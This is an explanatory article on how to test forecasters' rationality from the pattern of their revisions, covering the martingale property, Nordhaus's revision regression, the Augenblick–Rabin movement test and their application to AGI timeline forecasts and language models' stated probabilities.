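# Testing AI Forecasts and Language Models' Self-Assessments by How They Are Revised

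## Why a rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable on average

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) change their forecasts often, and since about 2020 most of the large changes have brought the expected dates closer. If the dates keep moving the same way, perhaps the forecasters were slow, and could have given today's forecast a year or two ago from evidence they already had. Most of the events in question have not happened yet, so outcomes cannot settle this. Economists and statisticians have a method that needs only the record of changes. It relies on the principle that a forecaster who uses all available information should be unable to predict, on average, how the forecast will next change.

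Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved both earlier and later, so the record is less one-sided than the complaint suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found movement towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward 13 years, to 2047. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) charts named people who had each published at least two forecasts, and their revisions changed direction. Most moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, several moved later and only one moved earlier over 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.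 The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, subtitled its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November the group moved its forecast much earlier in one step. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it now expects that by 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months before, the group member who expected such AI soonest had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

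### The forecasts and the terms

A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event or quantity. Revisions occur in expert timelines (the dates that specialists give for some level of AI), in answers to questions on forecasting platforms, and in the probabilities that language models state.

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's forecasts on questions with written rules for deciding the answer, and combines them into one forecast. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, the platform most often quoted on AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a different kind of series of forecasts, stating one probability when they begin to reason about a question and another when they finish. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treats the start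 of a model's output as its prior belief and the end as its posterior belief, and uses a second model to rate how confident the text sounds. The paper uses "belief" loosely, for what the output expresses, and takes no position on whether a model believes anything.

These series count as fixed-event forecasts only if the target stays the same while the forecasts change. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, uses the term for the economic forecasts on which researchers first ran such tests. Forecasts of "years until" an event don't qualify, since the number drops by one each year even if nobody learns anything. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the Metaculus median at 50 years away in 2020 and at 2033 as of February 2026. The number of years remaining fell by about 43, but a revision should measure the change in the forecast date, which moved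 about 37 years earlier.

The target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed definition, and the definition can matter more than who makes the forecast. Someone who gives 2040 under one definition and 2030 under another has not revised a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that the 2023 survey's forecast was 2047 for machines better than people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Metaculus question includes robotics. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a qualifying system should be able to do things like assemble a car from instructions. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition that excludes physical work. It requires AI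 to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. Even so, the panel's experts gave a median of 2050, conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It doesn't show how widely the forecaster's probability is spread across dates, or how the forecast has changed over time. In early 2025 the Metaculus community's median was 4 April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. The median then moved out to 2033 and back, and by late 2026 it was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in early 2025. Someone who compared only those two medians would conclude that the forecast had barely changed.

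When outcomes are known, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores 0.09, while forecasting 50% for everything scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best Brier score on average by stating the true probability given the evidence, and that probability is the benchmark in what follows.

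### The derivation

Suppose a forecaster will read a report tomorrow. She doesn't know what is in it, but she can list the things it might contain and work out what probability she would give the event in each case. The average of these possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, has to equal today's forecast. If it were higher, she would already have reason to think the event more likely than her forecast implies, and she should raise the forecast now.

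With a single yes-or-no piece of evidence E and a hypothesis H, this is ordinary probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is her present belief, and the right side is the average of the two beliefs she might hold next. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, adds that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

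The general version uses the law of iterated expectations, which says that averaging a set of better-informed averages gives back the less-informed average. Let Y be the thing to forecast, either a quantity or an event coded as 1 or 0. Let I₁ be everything the forecaster knows at time 1, and I₂ everything she knows at time 2, which includes I₁ because she forgets nothing. Her forecast at each time is the conditional mean, the average value of Y given what she knows:

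F₁ = E[Y | I₁] and F₂ = E[Y | I₂]

The expected value of the second forecast, seen from time 1, is then

E[F₂ | I₁] = E[ E[Y | I₂] | I₁ ] = E[Y | I₁] = F₁

The expected value of a future forecast equals the present forecast, which is called the martingale property. The revision, R₂ = F₂ − F₁, therefore has an expected value of zero given the information available at the first forecast, or E[R₂ | I₁] = 0.

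It follows that successive revisions are uncorrelated. By time 2 the forecaster knows her own last revision, R₂, so it is part of I₂. The next revision, R₃, has mean zero given I₂, and therefore

E[R₂ × R₃ | I₂] = R₂ × E[R₃ | I₂] = 0

Averaging over everything she might have known at time 2 gives zero, and since each revision also has mean zero, their covariance is zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, explain that any function of past beliefs could replace R₂, and that each choice gives a different test of the same property. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called the version that uses past revisions weak efficiency, which requires revisions and errors to be uncorrelated with the forecaster's own earlier revisions. The simplest way to check it is to correlate one revision with another or regress one on the other.

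The result applies to conditional means. A probability is a conditional mean, because it is the mean of a variable that is either 1 or 0, but a median date is not. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and will learn next year which it is. Her median is 2030. Next year it has a 60% chance of staying there and a 40% chance of moving to 2060, so on average it will move 12 years later even though she has made no error. Her mean date is 2042, and it will either fall by 12 years or rise by 18, with an expected change of zero. A drift in median dates is therefore weaker evidence of error than a drift in the stated probability of AGI by a particular year.

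### An urn

Suppose an urn is equally likely to be a "red urn", in which 70% of the balls are red, or a "blue urn", in which 30% are red. Someone draws a ball, shows it, and puts it back. The first ball is red. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the probability that it is the red urn rises from 50% to 70%.

The chance that the next ball is red is now 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A second red ball would raise the belief to 0.49 / 0.58, about 84.5%. A blue ball would cancel the first red one and return the belief to 50%.

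| Next ball | Chance | New belief | Change (points) | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 58% | 84.5% | +14.5 | +8.4 |
| Blue | 42% | 50% | −20 | −8.4 |

In the urn example, the belief will probably go up, but its expected change is zero because the less likely move, downward, is larger. A forecaster is therefore justified in raising a forecast now only if its expected change is above zero, not merely because it will probably rise.

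*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* grants that a Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but treats the history of other people's updates as evidence for updating now. That reasoning is sound if the history contains information that the forecast has left out. It comes close to a mistake, though, because a feeling that the forecast date is more likely to move earlier than later isn't enough reason to update.

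Runs of revisions in the same direction are also more common than intuition suggests. In the urn, the first three balls are all the same colour 37% of the time, so a flawless forecaster's first three revisions all point the same way in 37% of cases, against 25% if each direction were a coin toss. Counting only ups and downs would therefore make her look slow to update, but multiplying each revision by the next, with their sizes included, would not, because the products average to zero. If fifty such forecasters watch the same urn, all fifty will revise in the same direction. The unanimity of early 2026 may have a similar cause, since those forecasters were reading much of the same news.

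A forecaster's own expected revision is always zero if her probabilities are consistent. An outside observer with many of her records will see revisions that average zero only if her starting probabilities also match how the world behaves. Suppose nine urns in ten are red urns and she still starts from 50%. After one red ball she says 70%, as before, but the next ball is now red about 68% of the time, and on average her belief rises to 73.5%. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but her revisions are predictable because her starting probability was too low. In the record, this would look much the same as a slow response to news.

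Both readings are plausible for forecasts of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and Todd had all mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older one. When two trends look equally likely, the conditional mean is about halfway between them, so a forecaster who reports it will have to revise upward if the faster trend continues. Todd counts this as a mistake, but it needn't be one. Todd also admits to misreading how benchmark scores grow, since on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Revision tests are meant to find errors like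 this second one, which push many forecasts in the same direction and could have been corrected at the time.

### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a move from 50% to 70%, as it does after the first red ball.

Smoothing means moving a forecast only part of the way now, say to 60%, and the rest later. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found signs of smoothing in about 1,200 revisions by major economic forecasters, who took in news slowly and seemed averse to large, rapid changes.

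Anchoring means giving lasting extra weight to a fixed starting value, such as one's first forecast. A forecaster anchored to an initial 50% might stop at 62% when the evidence supports a higher forecast. Unlike a forecaster who spreads each revision over time, they would not close the gap as long as the anchoring lasted.

Overreaction is a move further than the evidence warrants, perhaps to 85%. Later revisions then tend to reverse it.

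Entrenchment is a tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence. An entrenched forecaster who has reached 70% goes on to 75% and then 80% after draws that favour neither urn. The idea, which He and colleagues apply to language models, comes from research on confirmation bias in people.

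## Testing whether one revision predicts the next

Smoothing and overreaction both leave a pattern in the order of a forecaster's revisions. The test that Nordhaus proposed for it is a regression, which fits the straight line that best predicts each revision from the one before:

R(t) = a + b × R(t−1) + e(t)

R(t) is the revision F(t) − F(t−1), a is a constant, b is the slope, and e(t) is the part of R(t) that the previous revision does not predict. For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and if it is negative, they tend to reverse.

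Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of macroeconomic variables, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation between revisions was positive in 50 of the 51 tests, whereas efficient forecasters would have produced roughly equal numbers of positive and negative correlations. A single oil shock could have moved many of those forecasts together, so there may be far fewer than 51 independent tests, but chance is still a poor explanation. The count also ignores size, treating a correlation of 0.05 the same as one of 0.5. Nordhaus and Durlauf, who had studied four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982, also saw possible signs of herding towards the consensus. A forecaster who closes part of the gap to the consensus each quarter would also produce positively correlated revisions, even without disliking large changes.

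The test needs no outcomes, which is most of its appeal for AI. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008) valued this in *Here Is the News*, a study of the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters, because statistical offices keep revising their GDP figures. With a test on revisions, researchers don't have to choose which figure to count as the truth.

The constant matters as much as the slope. Suppose a forecaster's date for AGI moves about two years earlier at every revision, with small random differences. The regression would give a constant of about −2 and a slope near zero, because the constant captures the steady drift and the previous revision adds nothing to the prediction. Someone who reported only the slope would miss this drift, which is the fault that critics of AI timelines have in mind. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, therefore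 counted forecasts as efficient only if the constant was zero as well as the slopes.

### Smoothing

Let F*(t) be the efficient forecast at time t. Its own revisions are the news, n(t) = F*(t) − F*(t−1), which has mean zero and is uncorrelated with earlier revisions. A forecaster who smooths mixes her last forecast with the efficient one:

F(t) = λF(t−1) + (1−λ)F*(t)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger λ means slower adjustment. Writing the same equation for time t−1 and subtracting it gives

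R(t) = λR(t−1) + (1−λ)n(t)

This is Nordhaus's regression with a constant of zero and a slope of λ. The news term is unrelated to R(t−1), so with enough data the estimated slope approaches λ.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and some development warrants moving her mean date for AGI eight years earlier. Her first three revisions are −4, −2 and −1 years, which together cover seven of the eight. Revisions two steps apart are also correlated, at λ², or 0.25, because she takes several steps to catch up.

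The result depends on how often someone records the forecast. If a forecaster revises every quarter with λ at 0.5 but publishes only one forecast a year, the correlation between her successive yearly revisions is about 0.21, because most of the catching up happens between publications. Many AI experts publish a date once a year or less, so they could be smoothing heavily from month to month and show little sign of it in their published forecasts.

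### Overreaction

A forecaster who overreacts starts from the efficient forecast and adds an extra helping of the latest news:

F(t) = F*(t) + θn(t)

With θ = 0.5 she moves half as far again as she should. By her next forecast she has dropped that exaggeration and added a new one, so

R(t) = (1+θ)n(t) − θn(t−1)

News worth −8 years now produces a revision of −12 followed by one of +4. Each piece of news enters two successive revisions with opposite signs, which makes neighbouring revisions negatively correlated. If σ² is the variance of the news, their covariance is −θ(1+θ)σ² and the variance of each revision is [(1+θ)² + θ²]σ². Dividing one by the other gives the revision autocorrelation:

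−θ(1+θ) / [(1+θ)² + θ²]

For θ = 0.5 this is −0.75 / 2.5, or −0.3. Mild overreaction is much harder to detect, since θ = 0.1 gives only −0.09. The figure never falls below −0.5, however large θ is. Revisions two steps apart are uncorrelated, unlike the smoother's, because in this model the correction is complete after one step.

### Anchoring

Now suppose she keeps giving some weight, α, to her very first forecast:

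F(t) = αF(0) + (1−α)F*(t)

F(0) never changes, so it cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the next:

R(t) = (1−α)n(t)

Anchoring shrinks every revision by the same proportion. Since the news is uncorrelated over time, the revisions are too, and the slope in Nordhaus's regression is zero however strong the anchor is. The anchored forecaster in the previous section, who stopped at 62% instead of 70%, had an α of 0.4 and would pass the test.

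With α at 0.5, news worth −8 years moves her forecast by −4 and no further. Her first revision is the same as the smoother's, but the smoother then revises by −2 and −1. Her record could be that of an efficient forecaster who heard weaker news, and the missing four years show up only in her error when the event happens. This is a serious gap in the method for AGI forecasts, because someone who settled on 2060 a decade ago and still gives that date half the weight could revise every year without the regression ever detecting that weight.

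### Adding the outcomes

Where outcomes exist, a companion test regresses the forecast error on the revision that came before it:

Y − F(t) = c + d × R(t) + u(t)

Y is the outcome, and u(t) is the unpredicted remainder. Bakhshi and colleagues derive this test and Nordhaus's from one identity. Today's error is the sum of all future revisions, if the step from the final forecast to the known outcome counts as a revision. An efficient forecaster's future revisions are unpredictable, so today's error must be unpredictable too.

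The smoother fails this test as well. Rearranging her formula shows that F*(t) − F(t), the distance she still has to go, is λ/(1−λ) times her latest revision. With λ = 0.5 the slope d is 1, so after moving −4 she still has −4 to go. If the anchored forecaster's first forecast was efficient, her d is α/(1−α), which is also 1 when α = 0.5.

| Forecaster | Revisions after news worth −8 years | Slope on previous revision (b) | Slope of error on revision (d) |
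|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.5 | −4, −2, −1, … | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overreaction, θ = 0.5 | −12, +4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Anchoring, α = 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

The error regression catches the anchored forecaster but cannot tell her from the smoother. It takes both slopes to separate them.

Economists now often call the error regression the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression, after Coibion and Gorodnichenko, who ran it on consensus forecasts of inflation and other economic variables in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They estimated a positive slope, meaning that the average forecast had not moved far enough. They explained this by forecasters' limited information, without assuming faulty reasoning.

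The same regression gives a different result for individual forecasters. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) ran it on forecasts of 16 economic and financial variables from two American surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. For most series, a typical forecaster's revision predicted an error in the opposite direction, even though the forecasters' average forecast underreacted. This can happen when each person sees different information. They also fitted a model in which forecasters exaggerate the latest news by a factor θ, much as in the simple formula above. Their estimates of θ averaged 0.6 and were significantly positive for 17 of 20 series. In the simple formula, a θ of 0.6 would give a revision autocorrelation of about −0.33.

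Errors in one series of forecasts overlap much more than revisions do, because a surprise shortly before the outcome enters the error of every forecast made before it. Bakhshi and colleagues met this problem in a Merrill Lynch survey of about 70 fund managers, who forecast British inflation for each of seven Decembers, typically every month for two years. The average error differed significantly from zero for all seven dates, but Bakhshi and colleagues did not treat any single one of these results as evidence of irrationality, since one late shock can make all the forecasts of an event wrong in the same direction. Errors were unrelated to past revisions for five of the seven dates, and the tests on revisions showed no significant inefficiency once they allowed for serial correlation.

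Even after AGI arrives, a forecaster's revisions will be better data than her errors. If she made a hundred dated forecasts, she will have a hundred errors, but because all of them are measured against the same event, they will be closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### How many revisions a test needs

Individual series are usually short. Nine forecasts give eight revisions and only seven pairs of neighbouring revisions. Many people with AGI timelines on public record have published only two forecasts, which give one revision and no pairs.

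Short series also bias the estimated slope downward. If the regression includes an estimated constant, the slope for an efficient forecaster will be too low on average by roughly one divided by the number of revisions. With eight revisions, the bias is about −0.12, which can hide some smoothing or look like slight overreaction.

Clements suggested pooling across events. A researcher with short series of GDP forecasts for each of several years can put all the pairs into one regression and estimate a single slope. Joutz, Clements and Stekler (2007), in *An evaluation of the forecasts of the federal reserve*, pooled across forecasting horizons instead and found smoothing in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts for 1974 to 1997. An auditor of AI forecasts could likewise pool one person's forecasts of several benchmarks or milestones. This assumes that the slope is the same for all of them.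 If a forecaster smooths on AGI and overreacts to benchmark results, the pooled slope might be near zero. Pooling also doesn't remove the short-series bias if every series keeps its own constant.

The number of pairs needed follows from a short calculation. With n independent pairs and no true correlation, the estimated correlation scatters around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n. The usual 5% test rejects efficiency when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of landing beyond that line, the true correlation must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Setting the correlation r equal to 2.8/√n and solving for n gives

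n = 7.84 / r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.3, positive or negative, therefore takes about 87 independent revisions, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 784. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) uses more exact methods and gives nearly the same numbers, 85 and 783.

These are large numbers for anyone studying AI forecasts. The overreacting forecaster with θ = 0.5 has an autocorrelation of −0.3. She would need to publish every month for more than seven years before a test on her record alone had a good chance of detecting the overreaction. The smoother with λ = 0.5 is easier to detect, requiring about 31 pairs if every quarterly forecast is available. If only her yearly forecasts are public, the correlation falls to 0.21 and the test needs more than 170 pairs, which would take more than 170 years to collect. Adding more people helps less when they are all reacting to the same news.

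Finding no significant correlation in a small sample is weak evidence of efficiency, because with 20 pairs, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 is only about one in four. Cohen describes psychologists reading too much into such results, citing a review of one journal's 1984 volume. In seven of the volume's studies, researchers took a non-significant result as confirmation that an effect did not exist, although the studies' median chance of detecting a medium-sized effect was 25%.

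### Interpreting a slope that is not zero

Economists have run Nordhaus's regression on many kinds of forecast, with very mixed results. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected the average slopes from several studies, including Clements's:

| Forecasts | Average slope |
|---|---|
| British GDP, National Institute of Economic and Social Research | −0.41 |
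| British inflation, same institute | −0.23 |
| Corn production, US Department of Agriculture | 0.40 |
| Soybean production, same department | 0.21 |
| GDP in the G7 countries, individual forecasters | 0.09 |
| Inflation in the G7 countries, individual forecasters | −0.04 |
| GDP in 12 countries, pooled forecasts | 0.31 |
| Inflation in 12 countries, pooled forecasts | 0.16 |

These slopes would usually suggest that the Department of Agriculture smooths its forecasts and the National Institute overreacts. Some of them may not differ reliably from zero. Five of Clements's ten estimates for the National Institute were significant, and Franses and colleagues think studies in this field reject efficiency too often because many use biased standard errors. Averaging may itself explain part of the gap between individual and pooled forecasts.

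*Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions* (Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2013), a later version of the paper, challenges the usual reading. It treats each published forecast as the sum of a statistical model's output and the forecaster's intuition. If the forecaster publishes the model's output unchanged, the slope is zero. If she adds hunches unrelated to the news, the slope is negative, because a passing hunch moves the forecast one way when she adds it and back when she drops it.

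The size of the effect depends on how long the hunches last. If a forecaster relies on intuition alone, and her hunches have a correlation of ρ from one forecast to the next, the slope is (ρ−1)/2. Fresh hunches each time give a slope of −0.5, while long-lived ones, with ρ at 0.8, give −0.1. She has not overreacted in either case, though a negative slope would normally be read as overreaction. Measurement noise in a recorded belief also pushes the slope negative. Chang and colleagues construct a case in which intuition pulls against both the latest news and the news before it. They count both as smoothing, yet the slope is still negative.

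Boero and colleagues pooled the individual inflation forecasts from the Bank of England's survey and found a clearly negative correlation between neighbouring revisions, but no significant correlation between revisions two steps apart. Either overreaction or random individual error would produce that pattern. They assumed random error in their model, so they tested efficiency on revisions at least two steps apart, where such short-lived errors no longer interfere. Smoothing would still show up there, but the signal would be weaker, since with λ at 0.5 the correlation at two steps is 0.25 before any noise reduces it.

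A forecaster who underreacts to both current and past news can still have a positive slope. It is enough that her shortfall shrinks with time. Chang and colleagues conclude that a positive slope requires underreaction to current news and overreaction to past news, but their own formula doesn't require the overreaction. For example, the smoother with λ = 0.5 makes a forecast that falls short by half of the latest news and by a quarter of the news before it, and her slope is +0.5. A positive slope in one person's forecasts is thus fairly good evidence of a slow response to news, whatever the reason, while a negative slope has too many possible causes to count as overreaction without further evidence.

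Chang and colleagues recommend separating the causes by fitting a statistical model to past values of the quantity being forecast. The model gives estimates of the news and of what a purely statistical forecast would have been. Subtracting that forecast from the published one gives an estimate of the intuition. This is practical for inflation or GDP, which have decades of data, and it might work for an AI benchmark with a long enough run of scores, but the arrival date of AGI has no past values to fit.

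## Testing sequences of probabilities

Moving a forecast date by ten years may be a large revision for one forecaster and a small one for another who was much less sure, and the dates alone don't show how sure each was. Probabilities, unlike dates, have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. They also show how unsure the forecaster is, since 50% is as uncertain as a forecast can be and 99% is nearly settled. A sequence of probabilities therefore lets us compare how much a forecaster changed her mind with how much her uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) built a test on that comparison in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the journal version of their 2019 working paper.

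### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a sequence of probabilities. Uncertainty at a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of the sequence minus the uncertainty at the end. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, regardless of what kind of news arrives or how often. If the sequence runs until the answer is known, expected movement equals p(1 − p) at the starting probability.

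The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is excess movement, the movement in that step minus the uncertainty reduction. On the right, the forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of q is p, so the product averages zero. Excess movement summed over any number of steps therefore also averages zero. This is the martingale property again, with 2p − 1 in place of the previous revision in Nordhaus's regression.

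The right side is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves further away. It is zero for a step that starts at exactly 50%, so a forecaster who always jumped from 50% to 75% would pass the test, even though her next move is perfectly predictable.

A forecast that follows the path 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 1 changes by 0.2 four times and then by 0.5, so its movement is 4 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.41. Its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so its excess movement is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. All of the excess comes from the two falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which contribute 0.08 each.

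A version of the test works for mean dates, but it also requires the forecaster's variance. Augenblick and Rabin show that expected squared revisions equal the expected fall in variance. The forecaster described earlier, who split her forecast between 2030 and 2060, had a variance of 216. Her possible revisions were −12 and +18 years, so her expected squared revision was 0.6 × 144 + 0.4 × 324, which is also 216. Without the variance, the dates can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because any sequence of expected values, however wild, is highly likely for some rational forecaster. Someone whose AGI date swings by decades may just have a very wide distribution.

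### What a single path can show

A flawless observer could produce the path above, which has 64% more movement than uncertainty reduction, by seeing red, blue, red and blue and then learning that the urn is the red one. If many such observers each see four balls before learning the answer, about 18% of them will have exactly this much movement. About another 8% will have roughly twice as much or more, because most of the balls they saw were the misleading colour and learning the answer then reverses their belief. The rest will have less, and the average movement across all the observers will be 0.25.

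Rejecting rationality from a single path requires far more movement. A rational forecaster's movement is never negative and averages 0.25 from a starting point of 50%, so it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is close to 1.31, which is still more than three times the movement in the example.

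Too little movement in a single sequence of probabilities is never grounds for rejecting rationality. Suppose a politician will win an election unless she commits a gaffe in the last 100 days, and she has a 50% chance of avoiding one. If no gaffe occurs, a rational observer's probability that she will win rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than one percentage point, and total movement is below 0.003. This happens half the time. In the other half, a gaffe causes one large fall, and movement averages about 0.5.

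The practical test therefore pools many sequences and checks whether their average excess movement differs significantly from zero, given its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, because below that a run of tiny rational changes, like the politician's, can look significant. About 12 resolved questions that each started at 50% would reach that total on average, as would about 34 that started at 10%. Twelve questions on AI benchmarks that all moved on the same model release would provide less evidence than twelve independent questions.

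### How much one credence can grow

A different result does apply to a single path and is useful for small probabilities. A rational forecaster's credence (the probability she gives to a claim) has at most a 1 in k chance of ever growing k-fold.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% probability, and we ask how likely she is ever to reach 10%. Imagine that she stops updating if she gets there. By the martingale property, her expected final credence is still 1%. Her chance of reaching 10% can therefore be at most 10%, because a higher chance would bring the average above 1% even if her credence ended at zero in every other case. The same argument applies to doubt. Someone who is 99.99% sure should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%, because that would be a hundredfold rise in the probability of being wrong.

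The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to beliefs about existential risk from AI. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million should give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever putting it at 0.2%. If seeing a more impressive model would raise their estimate to 0.2%, and they think such a model is likely, their present estimate is too low. Carlsmith's own estimate had the same problem: in 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon more than doubled it, though the chance of ever doing so should have been at most 50%. Carlsmith had also estimated a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be developed by then, so the 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if it was developed. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant once such systems existed.

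Carlsmith thinks the old estimate may simply have been wrong, in which case it is best to say so and adopt the new one. The bound is not a reason to hold the new estimate down for consistency. A doubling is weak evidence against the old estimate, since a rational forecaster's estimate can double as often as half the time, while a hundredfold rise is strong evidence. People who write about changing their minds are also more likely than most to have changed them a lot, so their accounts will contain more large rises than the bound suggests.

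Repeated swings are also unlikely. A credence of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and a credence of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of ever returning to 20%. Ten round trips between those levels therefore have a probability below half a percent. Their total movement is only 0.2, far too little for the movement test to reject a single path. This bound on the probability holds only if someone chose the two levels in advance, because almost any path looks improbable if the levels are picked to fit it.

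### Which biases the movement test detects

Augenblick and Rabin model four biases with a small change to Bayes' rule. Written in odds, p/(1 − p), the rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence. In the urn, a red ball multiplies them by 7/3 and a blue ball divides them by 7/3. A biased forecaster gives one of the two parts the wrong weight:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (evidence)^β

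For a Bayesian, α and β both equal 1. Overreaction means β is above 1, and underreaction means it is below 1. Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to one's prior beliefs, means α is below 1. Confirmation bias means α is above 1, and it produces entrenchment.

Suppose the forecaster is correctly at 70% for the red urn, so that the next ball has a 58% chance of being red.

| Forecaster at 70% | After red | After blue | Average next belief | Excess movement |
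|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 84.5% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Overreaction, β = 2 | 92.7% | 30% | 66.4% | +0.015 |
| Underreaction, β = 0.5 | 78.1% | 60.4% | 70.7% | −0.003 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 78.1% | 39.6% | 61.9% | +0.032 |
| Confirmation bias, α = 2 | 92.7% | 70% | 83.2% | −0.053 |

Overreaction and base-rate neglect both pull the average back towards 50%, so the sign of the statistic can't distinguish them. An overreactor eventually becomes too certain, whereas a forecaster who neglects base rates never becomes certain enough. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that beliefs formed by neglecting base rates keep moving with the latest evidence without settling, and can weaken after evidence in their favour. For example, with α = 0.5, a forecaster at 90% who draws a red ball drops to 87.5%.

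In the extreme case, α = 0, she says 70% after every red ball and 30% after every blue one, however many she has seen. She would pass a calibration check, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, because the red urn is the right answer 70% of the time that she says 70%. Her movement grows with every change of colour while her uncertainty stays the same. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated at every moment and still ignore most of her evidence.

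Augenblick and Rabin simulated how often different tests would catch mild versions of these biases. Each simulated forecaster saw up to 100 signals, each right 75% of the time. The figures below are for 100 sequences and a 5% significance level.

| Error | Excess movement | Revision autocorrelation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction, β = 0.85 | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction, β = 1.2 | 62% | 14% | 3% |
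| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.95 | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias, α = 1.2 | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starting at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test has a large advantage on all four biases, but all four pull forecasts towards or away from 50%, which is what the test measures. Overreaction in this model also differs from the kind in which a forecaster exaggerates the latest news and drops the exaggeration at her next forecast. Augenblick and Rabin expect revision autocorrelation to detect that kind better.

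The last row matters for AI forecasts. If forecasters started with too low a probability of rapid progress but updated correctly from there, neither the movement test nor the autocorrelation test would reliably detect the error. A check on the average change would be much more likely to detect it, provided the questions were independent enough to count separately.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting odds

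The largest set of human forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin tested came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2014. The set contained 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people on 291 events. Movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction, a difference of more than four standard errors after allowing for many people forecasting the same events. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction for about 64% of forecasters.

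The tendency also persisted. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Augenblick and Rabin take this as a sign of a stable trait. They doubt that random error in the reports could explain the result, because the error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. But the tournament paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have been careless, and carelessness can also be a stable trait.

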